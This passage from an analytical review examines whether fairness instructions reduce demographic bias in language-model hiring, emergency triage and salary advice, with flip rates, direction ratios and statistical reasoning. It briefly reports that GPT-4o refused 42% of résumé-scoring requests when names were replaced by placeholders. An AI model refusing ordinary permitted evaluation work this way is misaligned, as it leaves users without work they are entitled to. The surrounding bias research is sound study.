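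Wording elsewhere in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. When the advertisement used inclusive language, such as a welcome to people from under-represented backgrounds, white candidates averaged 7.2 and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates averaged 8.3 to 8.5. Most of the models showed this pattern, and the gap was largest in Gemma 3, at up to 2 points. When the advertisement instead used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", scores fell for every group and the averages nearly converged. Mistral was the exception, rating non-white candidates 1.3 points below white ones.

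The candidates in this test had no qualifications, only a demographic label, which probably exaggerates the effect. An advertisement that welcomes under-represented candidates is also a fairly good reason to recommend the job to them. Since the gaps in the Meta test remained after the diversity passages were removed, inclusive language can't be the only cause of the lean.

A proper test of the hypothesis would compare a model's decisions with and without the fairness instruction, both before and after post-training, but none of these studies does that. Wang and colleagues compare models before and after post-training but describe no test of a fairness instruction, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi vary the advertisement.

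Two other studies do compare results with and without an instruction, on finished models. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 résumés, in a standard Japanese format, from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average than those with men's. With an instruction to disregard name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name, the difference was 0.14 points, which was not a significant change. The difference shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Llama 3.3 70B it grew from insignificant to clearly significant, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap. GPT-4o had the strongest preference for women without the instruction and a weaker one with it, which counts against the idea that instructions generally strengthen an existing preference.

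Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the difference because it made the male and female prompts identical. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. The instruction asked for fair and unbiased evaluation, citing the company's "values of diversity, equity, and inclusion". The models already tended to favour women in hiring, and neither this instruction nor a request for reasons consistently reduced bias. With one of these added to the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter Llama was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that models may overcompensate when a question seems to risk a biased answer.

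The results from Karvonen and Marks allow another rough check of the overcorrection hypothesis. Their legal warning explicitly forbids favouring disadvantaged groups, while the instruction about hidden assumptions mentions only the danger of excluding them. If the hypothesis is right, the second wording should produce larger gaps in favour of Black candidates. With the Meta details, it did so clearly in Mistral and GPT-4o and marginally in Claude. The gap was smaller in Gemini, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 12B, and the same in Gemma 3 27B. Overcorrection may well happen in particular models, but there is little direct evidence so far that it explains why instructions fail in general.

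### Bias or corrective

Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the pattern they found "prosocial overcorrection", but add that people disagree about whether favouring historically marginalised groups is a bias or a corrective. The argument for a corrective is based on discrimination by human employers. In the experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants. If a model only draws up the shortlist and people who discriminate make the final choice, a modest preference for marginalised applicants in the shortlist might make the overall result fairer.

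Gao and colleagues reject this, arguing that a screener that systematically favours any group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. Kitahara and Yamaguchi point out that departing from neutral evaluation can create legal liability whichever group benefits.

The models' lean is also a poor way to correct for discrimination by human employers. Human employers give disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses, the largest penalty of the three, yet the models penalise them as well. Women already have a 4% advantage with human employers, and the models give them the largest boost. Nobody chose these amounts, and a page about company culture can change them. An employer who wants to correct for past discrimination would need to decide how much to correct, for whom, and whether the law allows it.

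The dispute matters less than it seems for judging a fairness instruction. Two of the four instructions that Karvonen and Marks used told the models not to favour candidates of any race, but under both, all seven models still favoured Black candidates once the prompt described a real company.

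## Emergency triage: five models, one instruction, opposite effects

In *EQUITRIAGE*, published in May 2026, Young and Matthews had five models triage the same emergency patients with and without a fairness instruction, a comparison Karvonen and Marks did not make. The instruction nearly tripled one model's flip rate, nearly quadrupled another's, raised a third's moderately, and left the other two roughly unchanged.

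### The urgency scale and the patients

About 94% of US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). A nurse first checks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention. Patients who do are level 1, and those who are at high risk, confused or in severe pain or distress are level 2. For everyone else, the level depends on how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, the patient will probably need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5. Finally, the nurse checks for dangerous vital signs, which can move a patient to a more urgent level.

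The scale leaves a lot to judgement. In studies the handbook cites, staff assigned the right level only 59% of the time. The handbook also acknowledges that racism and other biases lead to inaccurate triage, and that some practice cases in its previous edition reinforced bias.

Young and Matthews took their cases from *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), a database of about 425,000 emergency stays at one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. They sampled 9,368 cases, balanced across the five levels and eight kinds of complaint. Critically ill patients (level 1) therefore make up 16.8% of the sample, compared with 5.9% at the hospital.

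The database contains no names, so the researchers drew each patient's first name from a list of 20 that matched the patient's gender and recorded race. For the second version of each pair, they used the other gender's list. In one pair, a 59-year-old woman called Keisha becomes a 59-year-old man called DeShawn. Both have abdominal pain rated 8 and take 46 breaths a minute.

The records also contain the level that the hospital assigned, so the models can be compared with human triage. MIMIC's *The triage table*, part of the database's documentation, explains that a single care provider assessed each patient, so the comparison measures agreement with one person's judgement, which may itself be biased. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes a language model trained to imitate recorded triage decisions. When the researchers swapped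 the patients' gender, the model's answers differed consistently by gender, first with French records and then with MIMIC data. A model that matched human triage perfectly could therefore reproduce a human bias.

Young and Matthews measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases that the human put at level i and the model at level j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected there if the two sets of answers were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Because the difference in levels is squared, a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement.

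### Four conditions

The five models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. Each judged all 18,714 versions of the cases under four conditions.

The baseline condition used the plain triage-nurse prompt, which explained which end of the scale is urgent. The reasoning condition told the model to work step by step through the main complaint, the vital signs and the resources needed before assigning a level. The blinding condition used the baseline prompt but removed the line with the patient's name, age and gender and changed remaining pronouns to "they".

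The fourth condition, the fairness instruction, described the nurse as "committed to equitable care" and said to base the decision only on the main complaint, vital signs, acuity of symptoms and expected resource needs. It said that age, gender, race and name must not influence the judgement, and ended: "Treat identical clinical presentations identically regardless of who the patient is." A model that obeyed this sentence would have a flip rate of zero. The inclusion of age is odd because age is clinically relevant to triage, as Young and Matthews themselves point out when they discuss blinding.

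They describe this condition as adding only the fairness instruction, but the prompts printed in their appendix differ in two other ways. The fairness prompt omits the explanation of the scale and the request to keep the justification brief. The models presumably know the scale already, since it is widely used, but part of any difference between the two conditions could still come from the missing text.

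### What the models did without the instruction

In the baseline condition, four of the models flipped between 9.9% and 12.7% of pairs, and Nemotron flipped 43.8%. Among flipped pairs, DeepSeek gave the woman's version the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man's, and Gemini did so 1.34 times as often. Nemotron leaned slightly the other way, with a ratio of 0.92. The ratios for Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano were close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference.

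Chest pain produced the strongest lean. In DeepSeek, 91 of the chest-pain flips disadvantaged women and 10 disadvantaged men. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83, and its overall lean grew with the patient's age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and over. Young and Matthews note that this is the reverse of a known pattern in heart attacks, where young women do worst compared with men of the same age.

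Two common checks would not have detected any of this. The first compares how often each group is placed at level 1 or 2. The gap was at most 2.4 percentage points in any model, and Young and Matthews had decided in advance that anything below 5 was acceptable. The second compares hospital admission rates for women and men placed at the same level. For DeepSeek, these rates differed by at most 1.3 points at any level, so each level meant nearly the same thing for both genders.

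### What the instruction changed

The table gives each measure without the instruction and then with it. A direction ratio above 1 means that more flips disadvantaged women.

| Model | Flip rate | Direction ratio | Group gap (points) | Agreement with human triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% → 11.7% | 1.34 → 1.10 | 2.1 → 0.6 | 0.598 → 0.601 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% → 11.3% | 2.15 → 2.12 | 2.4 → 1.9 | 0.535 → 0.510 |
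| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% → 48.9% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.7 → 0.0 | 0.436 → 0.372 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% → 34.3% | 0.92 → 1.05 | 0.2 → 1.3 | 0.496 → 0.431 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% → 38.1% | 1.11 → 0.80 | 0.4 → 2.8 | 0.458 → 0.417 |

The instruction shrank Gemini's group gap by about 73%, moved its direction ratio most of the way to 1, and left its agreement with human triage unchanged. These results would make the instruction look like a success if Gemini had been the only model in the study. But Gemini still flipped about 1,100 of the 9,346 pairs, so an individual patient was as likely as before to get a different level under a different name and gender. The ratios imply that the group gap shrank because flips that disadvantaged women fell from about 630 to 570, while flips that disadvantaged men rose from about 470 to 520.

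With the instruction, the model was less biased against women, which is an improvement. But the instruction was to treat identical presentations identically, and the model did so no more often than without it.

DeepSeek had the most bias of the five models, and the instruction removed almost none of it. Its flip rate fell slightly, but the drop is within the range of uncertainty.

Nemotron showed the same pattern as Gemini, in a more extreme form. Its group gap fell to zero when rounded to a tenth of a point, which would be the instruction's best result by that measure. But its flip rate rose to 48.9%, so a patient's level changed in nearly half the pairs.

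The instruction backfired in Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano, which had been among the steadier models. With it, both far exceeded the 15% flip rate that Young and Matthews had set in advance as a sign of systematic bias. Mistral's extra flips went against women and men about equally. GPT-4.1 Nano's flips against women rose from about 490 to 1,580 and those against men from about 440 to 1,980, so it also developed a clear lean against men. Overcorrection of the kind proposed for hiring could explain that lean, but it would not explain why flips against women also tripled.

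The instruction affected agreement with human triage levels as well as the treatment of gender. GPT-4.1 Nano's answers were two or more levels away from the human level in 14% of cases without the instruction and 27% with it. For Mistral, the share rose from 17% to 24%. The human levels are an imperfect standard, but a gap of two levels can separate a patient who needs attention now from one who needs a single test.

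A hospital that monitored only the group gap would have missed all of this. All five models stayed below the 5-point limit with the instruction, including the two whose decisions had become much less stable.

A later audit of children's triage also found that models don't reliably follow such instructions. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) told ten open models to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and many other circumstances. They then added one such detail to a case and checked whether the triage level changed. After they dropped one model for unstable answers, the added details changed the level in 5% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. Some of the details, such as arrival by ambulance, can be medically relevant, though many are not. A note that the patient spoke English changed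 the answer of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, 19% of the time, even though that model gave identical answers when the researchers repeated the same input. The most consistent model was a version of Qwen the team had trained further on triage cases. Since every prompt contained the instruction, the audit doesn't show whether it helped.

### Blinding and step-by-step reasoning

| Model | Flip rate, blinded | Agreement, blinded | Flip rate, reasoning | Agreement, reasoning |
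|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5% | 0.584 | 11.6% | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11.9% | 0.446 | 57.5% | 0.359 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 63.5% | 0.208 | 63.9% | −0.017 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 13.5% | 0.456 | 46.9% | 0.366 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 4.8% | 0.417 | 46.9% | 0.268 |

Blinding nearly eliminated Gemini's flips, with little loss of agreement, and halved GPT-4.1 Nano's. DeepSeek's flip rate hardly changed, but its direction ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00. Mistral's flip rate rose slightly, and Nemotron's rose by 20 points.

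Once blinding removes the name, age, gender and pronouns, the two versions of a pair are the same text. The flips that remain in the last three models therefore can't come from gender, and they don't show that blinding failed. They measure how often each model changes its decision when given the same text twice.

Blinding lowered agreement with human triage in every model, most of all in Nemotron. Some of this loss may come from removing age. To isolate the effect of age, Young and Matthews also tested Gemini and DeepSeek with the name and gender removed but the age kept. DeepSeek's direction ratio then fell only to 1.25, and they concluded that age accounted for the rest of the bias.

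The researchers ran the new version, without the name and gender, once per pair and compared the answer with the one for the original case, which still showed both. A ratio above 1 may therefore reflect only the bias in the original answers. If they had removed the name and gender from both versions of each pair, the two texts would again have been identical, including the age.

The reasoning prompt had the worst results of the four conditions. It lowered agreement in all five models and raised the flip rate in every model except Gemini. Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1, and its agreement with human triage fell to about zero. Its direction ratio of 1.00 and group gap of 0.2 points looked excellent only because it gave nearly every patient the same level. Young and Matthews warn that Gemini's flip rate is uninformative here.

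The researchers' explanation is that a model forced to list risk factors treats each one as a reason for greater urgency. This may be right, but a fault in the test could produce a similar result. The prompt asked for the triage level at the end of the answer, and the researchers capped answers at 1,024 tokens. If the cap cut off a long answer before the level, the software that extracts it might have picked up a stray digit instead, such as the 1 that begins a numbered list. The researchers report only five unreadable answers in the study, so such errors could have passed as valid levels. Strangely, Gemini and Nemotron agreed moderately with human triage when asked directly, but did no better than chance after working through the case. The result is a good reason to test a reasoning prompt before using it in triage, but weak evidence that reasoning itself makes models less fair.

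### Why the instruction might have backfired

Young and Matthews suggest that fairness instructions can destabilise some models "by drawing attention to demographic attributes". This is plausible, since the instruction names age, gender and race in a prompt that would otherwise have been about symptoms, but none of their conditions tested it. They could have started by adding the fairness instruction to blinded cases, where gender could not have caused any extra flips. An equally long instruction about something irrelevant would also have helped.

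They also ran no repeat test with the instruction in place. Their only repeat test was on Gemini with the baseline prompt, through a different hosting service from the main results. That test can't show how much the other models' decisions vary between identical runs, and the variation can differ widely by model. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that when six models received identical clinical cases at default settings, the rate at which decisions changed ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

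The attention hypothesis also doesn't explain why the models differed, since Gemini and DeepSeek received the same instruction and their flip rates remained steady. Mistral Small and GPT-4.1 Nano are both small models, as their names suggest, and may be more sensitive to prompt changes. They were also the only two that Young and Matthews ran through the hosting service OpenRouter for the main results. Five models are too few to tell which of these differences matters, if any.

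### Recommendations and limits

Young and Matthews recommend validating a fairness instruction on each model before deployment. They also want hospitals to test triage models with matched pairs, broken down by complaint and urgency, instead of relying on group gaps alone, and to keep testing once a system is in use. The results support this advice whatever caused the extra flips. A hospital that had tested the instruction on Gemini and then switched to GPT-4.1 Nano to save money would have had no warning that the instruction affected the new model differently.

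They also recommend that a clinician confirm every assignment to level 1 or 2. This would catch patients whom the model had rated too urgent, but it would miss the more dangerous error of placing an urgent patient at level 3 or below, which DeepSeek made more often with women.

Young and Matthews state most of the study's limits themselves. All the cases come from one hospital, whose patients and record-keeping may be unusual. The models read a few lines of text, whereas a triage nurse can see how ill a patient looks, how hard they are breathing and whether they can walk. The researchers therefore describe the task as assigning levels from text, not as triage. They tested only one wording of the instruction, so a different sentence might have helped Mistral or harmed Gemini.

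None of the five is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to think at length before it answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason is a poor substitute for testing one. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tested three reasoning models on decisions based on tables of personal data. Thinking made the models more confident in the answer they were already leaning towards, which removed some flips and created others.

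Newer models still show gender bias in triage. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini sent young women to the emergency room less often than men with the same symptoms.

Young and Matthews also changed one of their hypotheses partway through. They had planned to judge each remedy by whether it reduced the group gap, but in pilot runs Gemini's and Nemotron's gaps were already below the 5-point limit. They then decided to count a remedy as successful if it either lowered the flip rate or moved the direction ratio closer to 1, provided that agreement with human triage fell by no more than 0.05. This standard is lenient enough that the instruction passes for DeepSeek with changes too small to matter. But they made the revision before testing Mistral or GPT-4.1 Nano, so they can't have chosen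 the new measures to highlight how the instruction backfired in those two models.

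## Do the extra flips come from gender or from general instability?

A model that changes a decision when the patient's gender changes may be responding to gender, or it may change its answers after almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured both effects. They chose 919 medical exam questions about diagnosis in which gender made no medical difference. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Rewording one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed 14.1%.

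A gap that small could easily be chance. In a 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.4% for gender and 6.0% for rewording, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. Gender probably had some effect of its own, but without the rewording rate for comparison, the whole 7.4% would have seemed to come from gender.

### An edit changes more than the attribute

Researchers can change a patient's gender in a text by replacing the pronouns, editing a line that reads "gender: male", or choosing a new name. Each edit also changes things unrelated to gender, such as which tokens the model receives and how common the resulting phrases are. Statisticians call such an edit a compound treatment. It isolates the effect of gender only if every way of wording the change would give the same result. Yang and colleagues argue that language models don't meet this condition because they react to changes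 in wording that don't affect the meaning.

To separate the two, they compared the gender edit with a harmless edit of the same size. For each case, they measured the share of tokens that the gender swap changed. GPT-5.2 then paraphrased the original, with up to 50 attempts to change nearly the same share. In one case the swap changed 1 token out of 58, so the matching paraphrase turned a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

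The matching matters because longer edits cause more flips. When the team raised the share of paraphrased tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. Without matching, a two-word gender swap would look harmless compared with a paraphrase that changes half the text.

To test whether gender caused more flips than paraphrasing, the team drew 919 questions at random from the original 919, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the two flip rates. They did this 10,000 times. For the smaller model, gender caused no more flips than paraphrasing in about 27% of the draws.

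They also used a finer measure, based on the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer. Let P be the probabilities for the original case, Q the probabilities after the edit, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

The divergence is 0 if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the probabilities before and after the edit move apart. If an edit lowers the chance of a yes from 95% to 85%, the divergence reflects the change, but the flip rate usually doesn't. For each case, the team subtracted the paraphrase's divergence from the gender swap's and tested whether the average difference was above 0.

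### Which effects survive the comparison

Yang and colleagues applied this method to MedPerturb, an earlier study that found that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. MedPerturb uses 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, make the patient sound uncertain, or make the language more colourful. Applying five measures to two Llama models gave 120 tests in total. Only five were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model, and none of the gender tests was significant.

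A hundred cases is a small sample, and on one question the smaller model answered yes for 99 of the 100 original descriptions, so flips were rare with every type of edit. But the method can detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did.

It also found a real gender bias in a different task. Two Qwen3 models read 4,472 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For the larger model, swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing, which most people would ignore. The team then estimated the direction of the change with a regression:

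Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the change in the log-odds of "professor", and dᵢ is +1 if the edit made the person female and −1 if it made them male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 in both models and is almost certainly not due to chance. A shift of that size would lower a 50% chance of "professor" to 38%. Few answers flipped, because the models' probabilities were nearly always much further from 50%.

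The re-examination of the 70 hypothetical decisions that Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2023 is less convincing, because none of the 14 comparisons with the 60-year-old white man passed the paraphrase control on either Llama 3.1 70B or the 8-billion-parameter model. On the 70B model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, and making them 100 years old instead of 60 lowered the log-odds by 0.72. This pattern resembles the published one for Claude 2.0.

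However, those tests measured how far the answers moved, not in which direction. A paraphrase might raise the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lower it by 1 in the other half, for an average of 0. An average of +1.00 is a consistent preference, even if no single answer moves further than it would after a paraphrase. The team did not run a directional test on these data or report the average shift that the paraphrases caused. The result shows that the Llama models are very sensitive to wording in general, but not whether they favour particular groups. It is also weak evidence about Claude 2.0, which the team did not test.

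Newer models can also be as sensitive to a prompt's layout as to demographics. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five 2026 models job applications, loan files and emergency cases that were identical except for the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant. In rankings of four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places. That was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the two effects could be equal.

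Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded the task instruction in two ways for some of the job applications. The race gap at first seemed to shift by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the Black and white names in that subset were on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the shift fell to 0.01. So rewording an instruction doesn't always change how a model treats different groups, though neither version was a fairness instruction.

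### How noise can hide a bias

Paraphrases control for sensitivity to wording. Randomness is a separate problem, and Bellibatlu and colleagues worked out how it combines with bias in a flip rate. Suppose that a model sends a woman to intensive care with probability p and an otherwise identical man with probability q. If each version runs once, the two decisions differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

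Half the part in square brackets is the average noise floor of the two versions. The bias adds only its square to the flip rate. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the noise floors are 48% and 50%, which average 49%. The 10-point gender gap raises the flip rate by only one point, to 50%.

A flip rate at the noise floor therefore doesn't prove fairness. The direction of the flips is much more informative. In the same example, only the woman goes to intensive care in 30% of pairs and only the man in 20%, and the difference between these rates is the full 10-point gap.

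Comparisons with noise are also easy to get wrong when there are more than two groups. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested names from six groups. An early draft compared the spread between the highest and lowest group scores with the difference between two repeat runs, found that the spread was about 2.4 times as large, and interpreted this as substantial bias. But the range of six random draws from a normal distribution averages 2.25 times the difference between two, so a completely fair model would have produced nearly the same ratio.

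After the correction, the size of the spread between groups often didn't match how consistently the groups were ordered. In two tests, an openly available model produced wide spreads but no consistent order. In four hiring tests, the spread was within the noise, but the order was consistent enough to be statistically significant, and names that suggested white men scored lowest.

### Blinded triage cases as a repeat test

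In the triage study, Young and Matthews ran a formal repeat test only on Gemini with the baseline prompt. But they describe the two texts in each blinded pair as identical, so these pairs can serve as a repeat test for every model. The paper mostly treats flips in these pairs as a sign of how well blinding works. The comparison below is a new analysis of the paper's published figures, not one of its findings.

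| Model | Same blinded text twice | Gender and name swapped | Swapped, with fairness instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 4.8% | 9.9% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11.9% | 12.0% | 11.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 13.5% | 12.7% | 34.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 63.5% | 43.8% | 48.9% |

Gemini almost always gave the same answer when a prompt was repeated, so nearly all of its baseline flips must come from the change of name and gender. That doesn't show that gender caused them, because even a perfectly repeatable model can react to any change in wording. Yang and colleagues saw this in MedPerturb. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated runs of the original text did. In 12 of those 14, including both that involved a gender swap, the edit did not clearly change the answers more than paraphrasing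 did. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop.

Young and Matthews ran something close to a paraphrase control by replacing a patient's name with another of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. This changed Gemini's answer in 18.5% of cases, more than the 11.7% for changing name and gender together. But they ran the prompts with the replaced names on a different server and, judging by the number of outputs they report, compared the answers with those from the original server. Changing only the gender gave 19.2%, and removing both name and gender gave 18.0%. The similar rates for such different edits suggest that the change of server caused many of the flips.

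DeepSeek ran on the same server throughout, so its results are easier to interpret. They show a gender bias only in the direction of its flips. Its baseline flip rate is almost equal to the rate at which it disagreed with itself on blinded text, but its flips went against women 2.15 times as often as against men, which noise can't explain. Replacing the name with another of the same gender flipped 9.9% of its answers, almost equally often against women and men (a ratio of 1.02). Changing only the gender flipped 11.0%, with a ratio of 1.57.

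Mistral's baseline flips look like noise by both tests, since they are no more frequent than flips on identical text and go in each direction about equally often. GPT-4.1 Nano's baseline flip rate is twice its rate on identical blinded text, so the changed name or gender probably accounts for some of its flips.

Nemotron shows the limits of this method. It disagreed with itself on 63.5% of blinded cases but flipped only 43.8% of baseline pairs. Under the formula for noise and bias, the flip rate should be at least as high as the average noise floor, because a squared bias can't be negative. The noise floor at baseline therefore can't be 63.5%, and the blinded text must be noisier than the full text, perhaps because removing the patient's age leaves more cases on the border between two levels. DeepSeek's name test also suggests that the blinded text is noisier, since it implies that the noise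 in the full text is no higher than about 9.9%.

Noise can therefore differ a lot between prompts, and the blinded rates don't measure how noisy the models were with the fairness instruction. If Mistral's noise floor rose to about 34% with the instruction, its extra flips had nothing to do with gender, but if it stayed near 13%, most of them came from the changed name or gender. No one has run the repeat test that would decide this.

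### Which way the extra flips went

The published direction ratios provide some of the missing evidence. With N pairs, a flip rate f and a direction ratio r, the counts are

flips against women = fN × r / (1 + r)

flips against men = fN / (1 + r)

The net lean is the difference between them as a share of all pairs, f(r − 1) / (r + 1). The paper does not report it, and the results below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded numbers.

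| Model | Net lean, baseline | With instruction: flips against women | With instruction: flips against men | Net lean, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7% against women | 570 | 520 | 0.6% against women |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5% against women | 1,580 | 1,980 | 4.2% against men |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.4% against women | 720 | 340 | 4.1% against women |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.5% against men | 1,640 | 1,560 | 0.8% against women |
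| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.8% against men | 2,240 | 2,330 | 1.0% against men |

With the instruction, GPT-4.1 Nano flipped 38.1% of 9,346 pairs, or about 3,560. At a ratio of 0.80, about 1,580 of these flips went against women and 1,980 against men. If the flips were pure noise, each would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would have a chance of less than one in a billion, so noise alone does not explain this model's flips.

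General instability could still explain most of the flips. Random flips could account for all 1,580 against women and the same number against men, leaving 400 against men that need another explanation. The number caused by gender could be higher than 400, because gender may also push some patients up and others down, and those effects cancel in the total.

The direction ratio of 0.80 makes this lean look mild, because it means only 1.25 flips against men for every one against women, compared with DeepSeek's 2.15 against women for every one against men. But GPT-4.1 Nano flipped about three times as many pairs with the instruction as DeepSeek did at baseline, so its net lean against men is almost as large as DeepSeek's against women. DeepSeek's was the largest lean any of the five models showed with the baseline prompt, under which GPT-4.1 Nano had treated the sexes about equally.

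Noise alone may explain Mistral's extra flips. With the instruction, its roughly 3,210 flips split nearly evenly between the two directions, and the 95% interval for the ratio, 0.98 to 1.12, includes 1. An even total can hide opposite biases, for example if the model rated women less urgent for chest pain and men less urgent for psychiatric complaints. Young and Matthews break down direction by complaint only for the baseline prompt, so their results can't rule this out.

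### What else changed in the prompt

The lean in GPT-4.1 Nano's answers shows that the patient's gender or name affected them when the prompt included the fairness instruction. The fairness wording may not have caused this, because the fairness prompt also left out two parts of the baseline prompt: the explanation of which end of the scale is urgent and the request for a brief justification.

The request for brevity may matter more than it seems. The baseline prompt ended: "Respond with your ESI level and a brief justification", which encourages a model to state the level first. In prompts without this sentence, the only guidance on format was the instruction at the end of each case to assign a level and "provide your reasoning". A model might reasonably have started to reason before choosing a level, as the step-by-step prompt instructed. The step-by-step prompt also left out the explanation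 of the scale.

The results for Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano fit this explanation. In the baseline and blinding conditions, which used the full baseline prompt, the two models' flip rates were between 4.8% and 13.5%. With the fairness and step-by-step prompts, which omitted both parts, the rates were between 34.3% and 46.9%. DeepSeek's results fit less well, since its flip rate stayed at 11.3% with the fairness prompt and rose to 57.5% with the step-by-step prompt. DeepSeek may have kept stating the level first unless told otherwise. Anyone with the stored answers could check where the level appeared in each one.

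A better design would add the fairness instruction to an unchanged baseline prompt and include a control like the one Morla and colleagues used when they tested a request to reason step by step. They added a procedural instruction of equal length that didn't ask for reasoning, to separate the effect of the request from that of a longer prompt.

### Why instability is still a harm

If Mistral's extra flips are noise, the instruction did not make it treat women or men worse as a group. But a patient could still be assigned level 3 when a second run of the same text would have produced level 2, and would then wait longer for no medical reason. Triage nurses are inconsistent too, but this inconsistency appeared when someone added an instruction meant to make triage fairer.

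Noise and bias also need different remedies. A hospital can reduce noise by running each case several times and taking the majority answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a majority of five runs cut one model's noise floor by 39%. Taking the majority doesn't remove a bias, however, and can enlarge it. Suppose a model puts a man at level 2 in 55% of runs and an identical woman in 45%. With a majority of five, the man gets level 2 about 59% of the time and the woman 41%, so the gap grows from 10 points to nearly 19. A hospital that mistook GPT-4.1 Nano's lean for noise could make it worse by taking majority answers.

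## Pay advice, call-centre scoring and recommendations: where instructions mostly helped

Fairness instructions worked better in some tasks than in triage. Three 2026 studies tested them on pay advice, the scoring of call-centre agents, and job and news recommendations. Measured bias fell in most comparisons, although one model got clearly worse at pay advice and some job recommendations became less even.

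### Salary estimates for identical graduates

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) studied the answers people in India might get if they asked a model what they should earn or charge. Its 39,150 prompts cover four subjects: the starting salary a computer-science graduate should expect, a software engineer's expected annual raise, the counter-offer to make to an employer, and the price a freelancer should quote. Each prompt mentions one of 87 demographic identifiers for caste, religion, region, gender, disability, or urban or rural location, while the rest of the prompt stays the same. Half the prompts are in English and half in Hinglish, the mix of Hindi and English that many Indians write online.

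The answers are numbers, so counting flips would treat a difference of one rupee like a difference of a million. The team instead used the relative pair gap. If a model gives the answers Sₐ and S_b to two prompts that differ only in the identifier, the gap is

Δ% = |Sₐ − S_b| / ((Sₐ + S_b) / 2) × 100

Suppose a model gives one graduate an expected salary of ₹900,000 a year and another, identical except for caste, ₹1,100,000. The ₹200,000 gap is 20% of the average of the two salaries. Nair and colleagues found an average gap of about this size across nine models and all four subjects. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest average gap, at 8.1%, and Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India, had the largest, at 37.9%.

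They tested a fairness instruction on the starting-salary question only. The prompts described graduates of six engineering colleges with high, medium or low grades, and they added one sentence to the system prompt: "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." The table shows how each model's average gap changed.

| Model | English | Hinglish |
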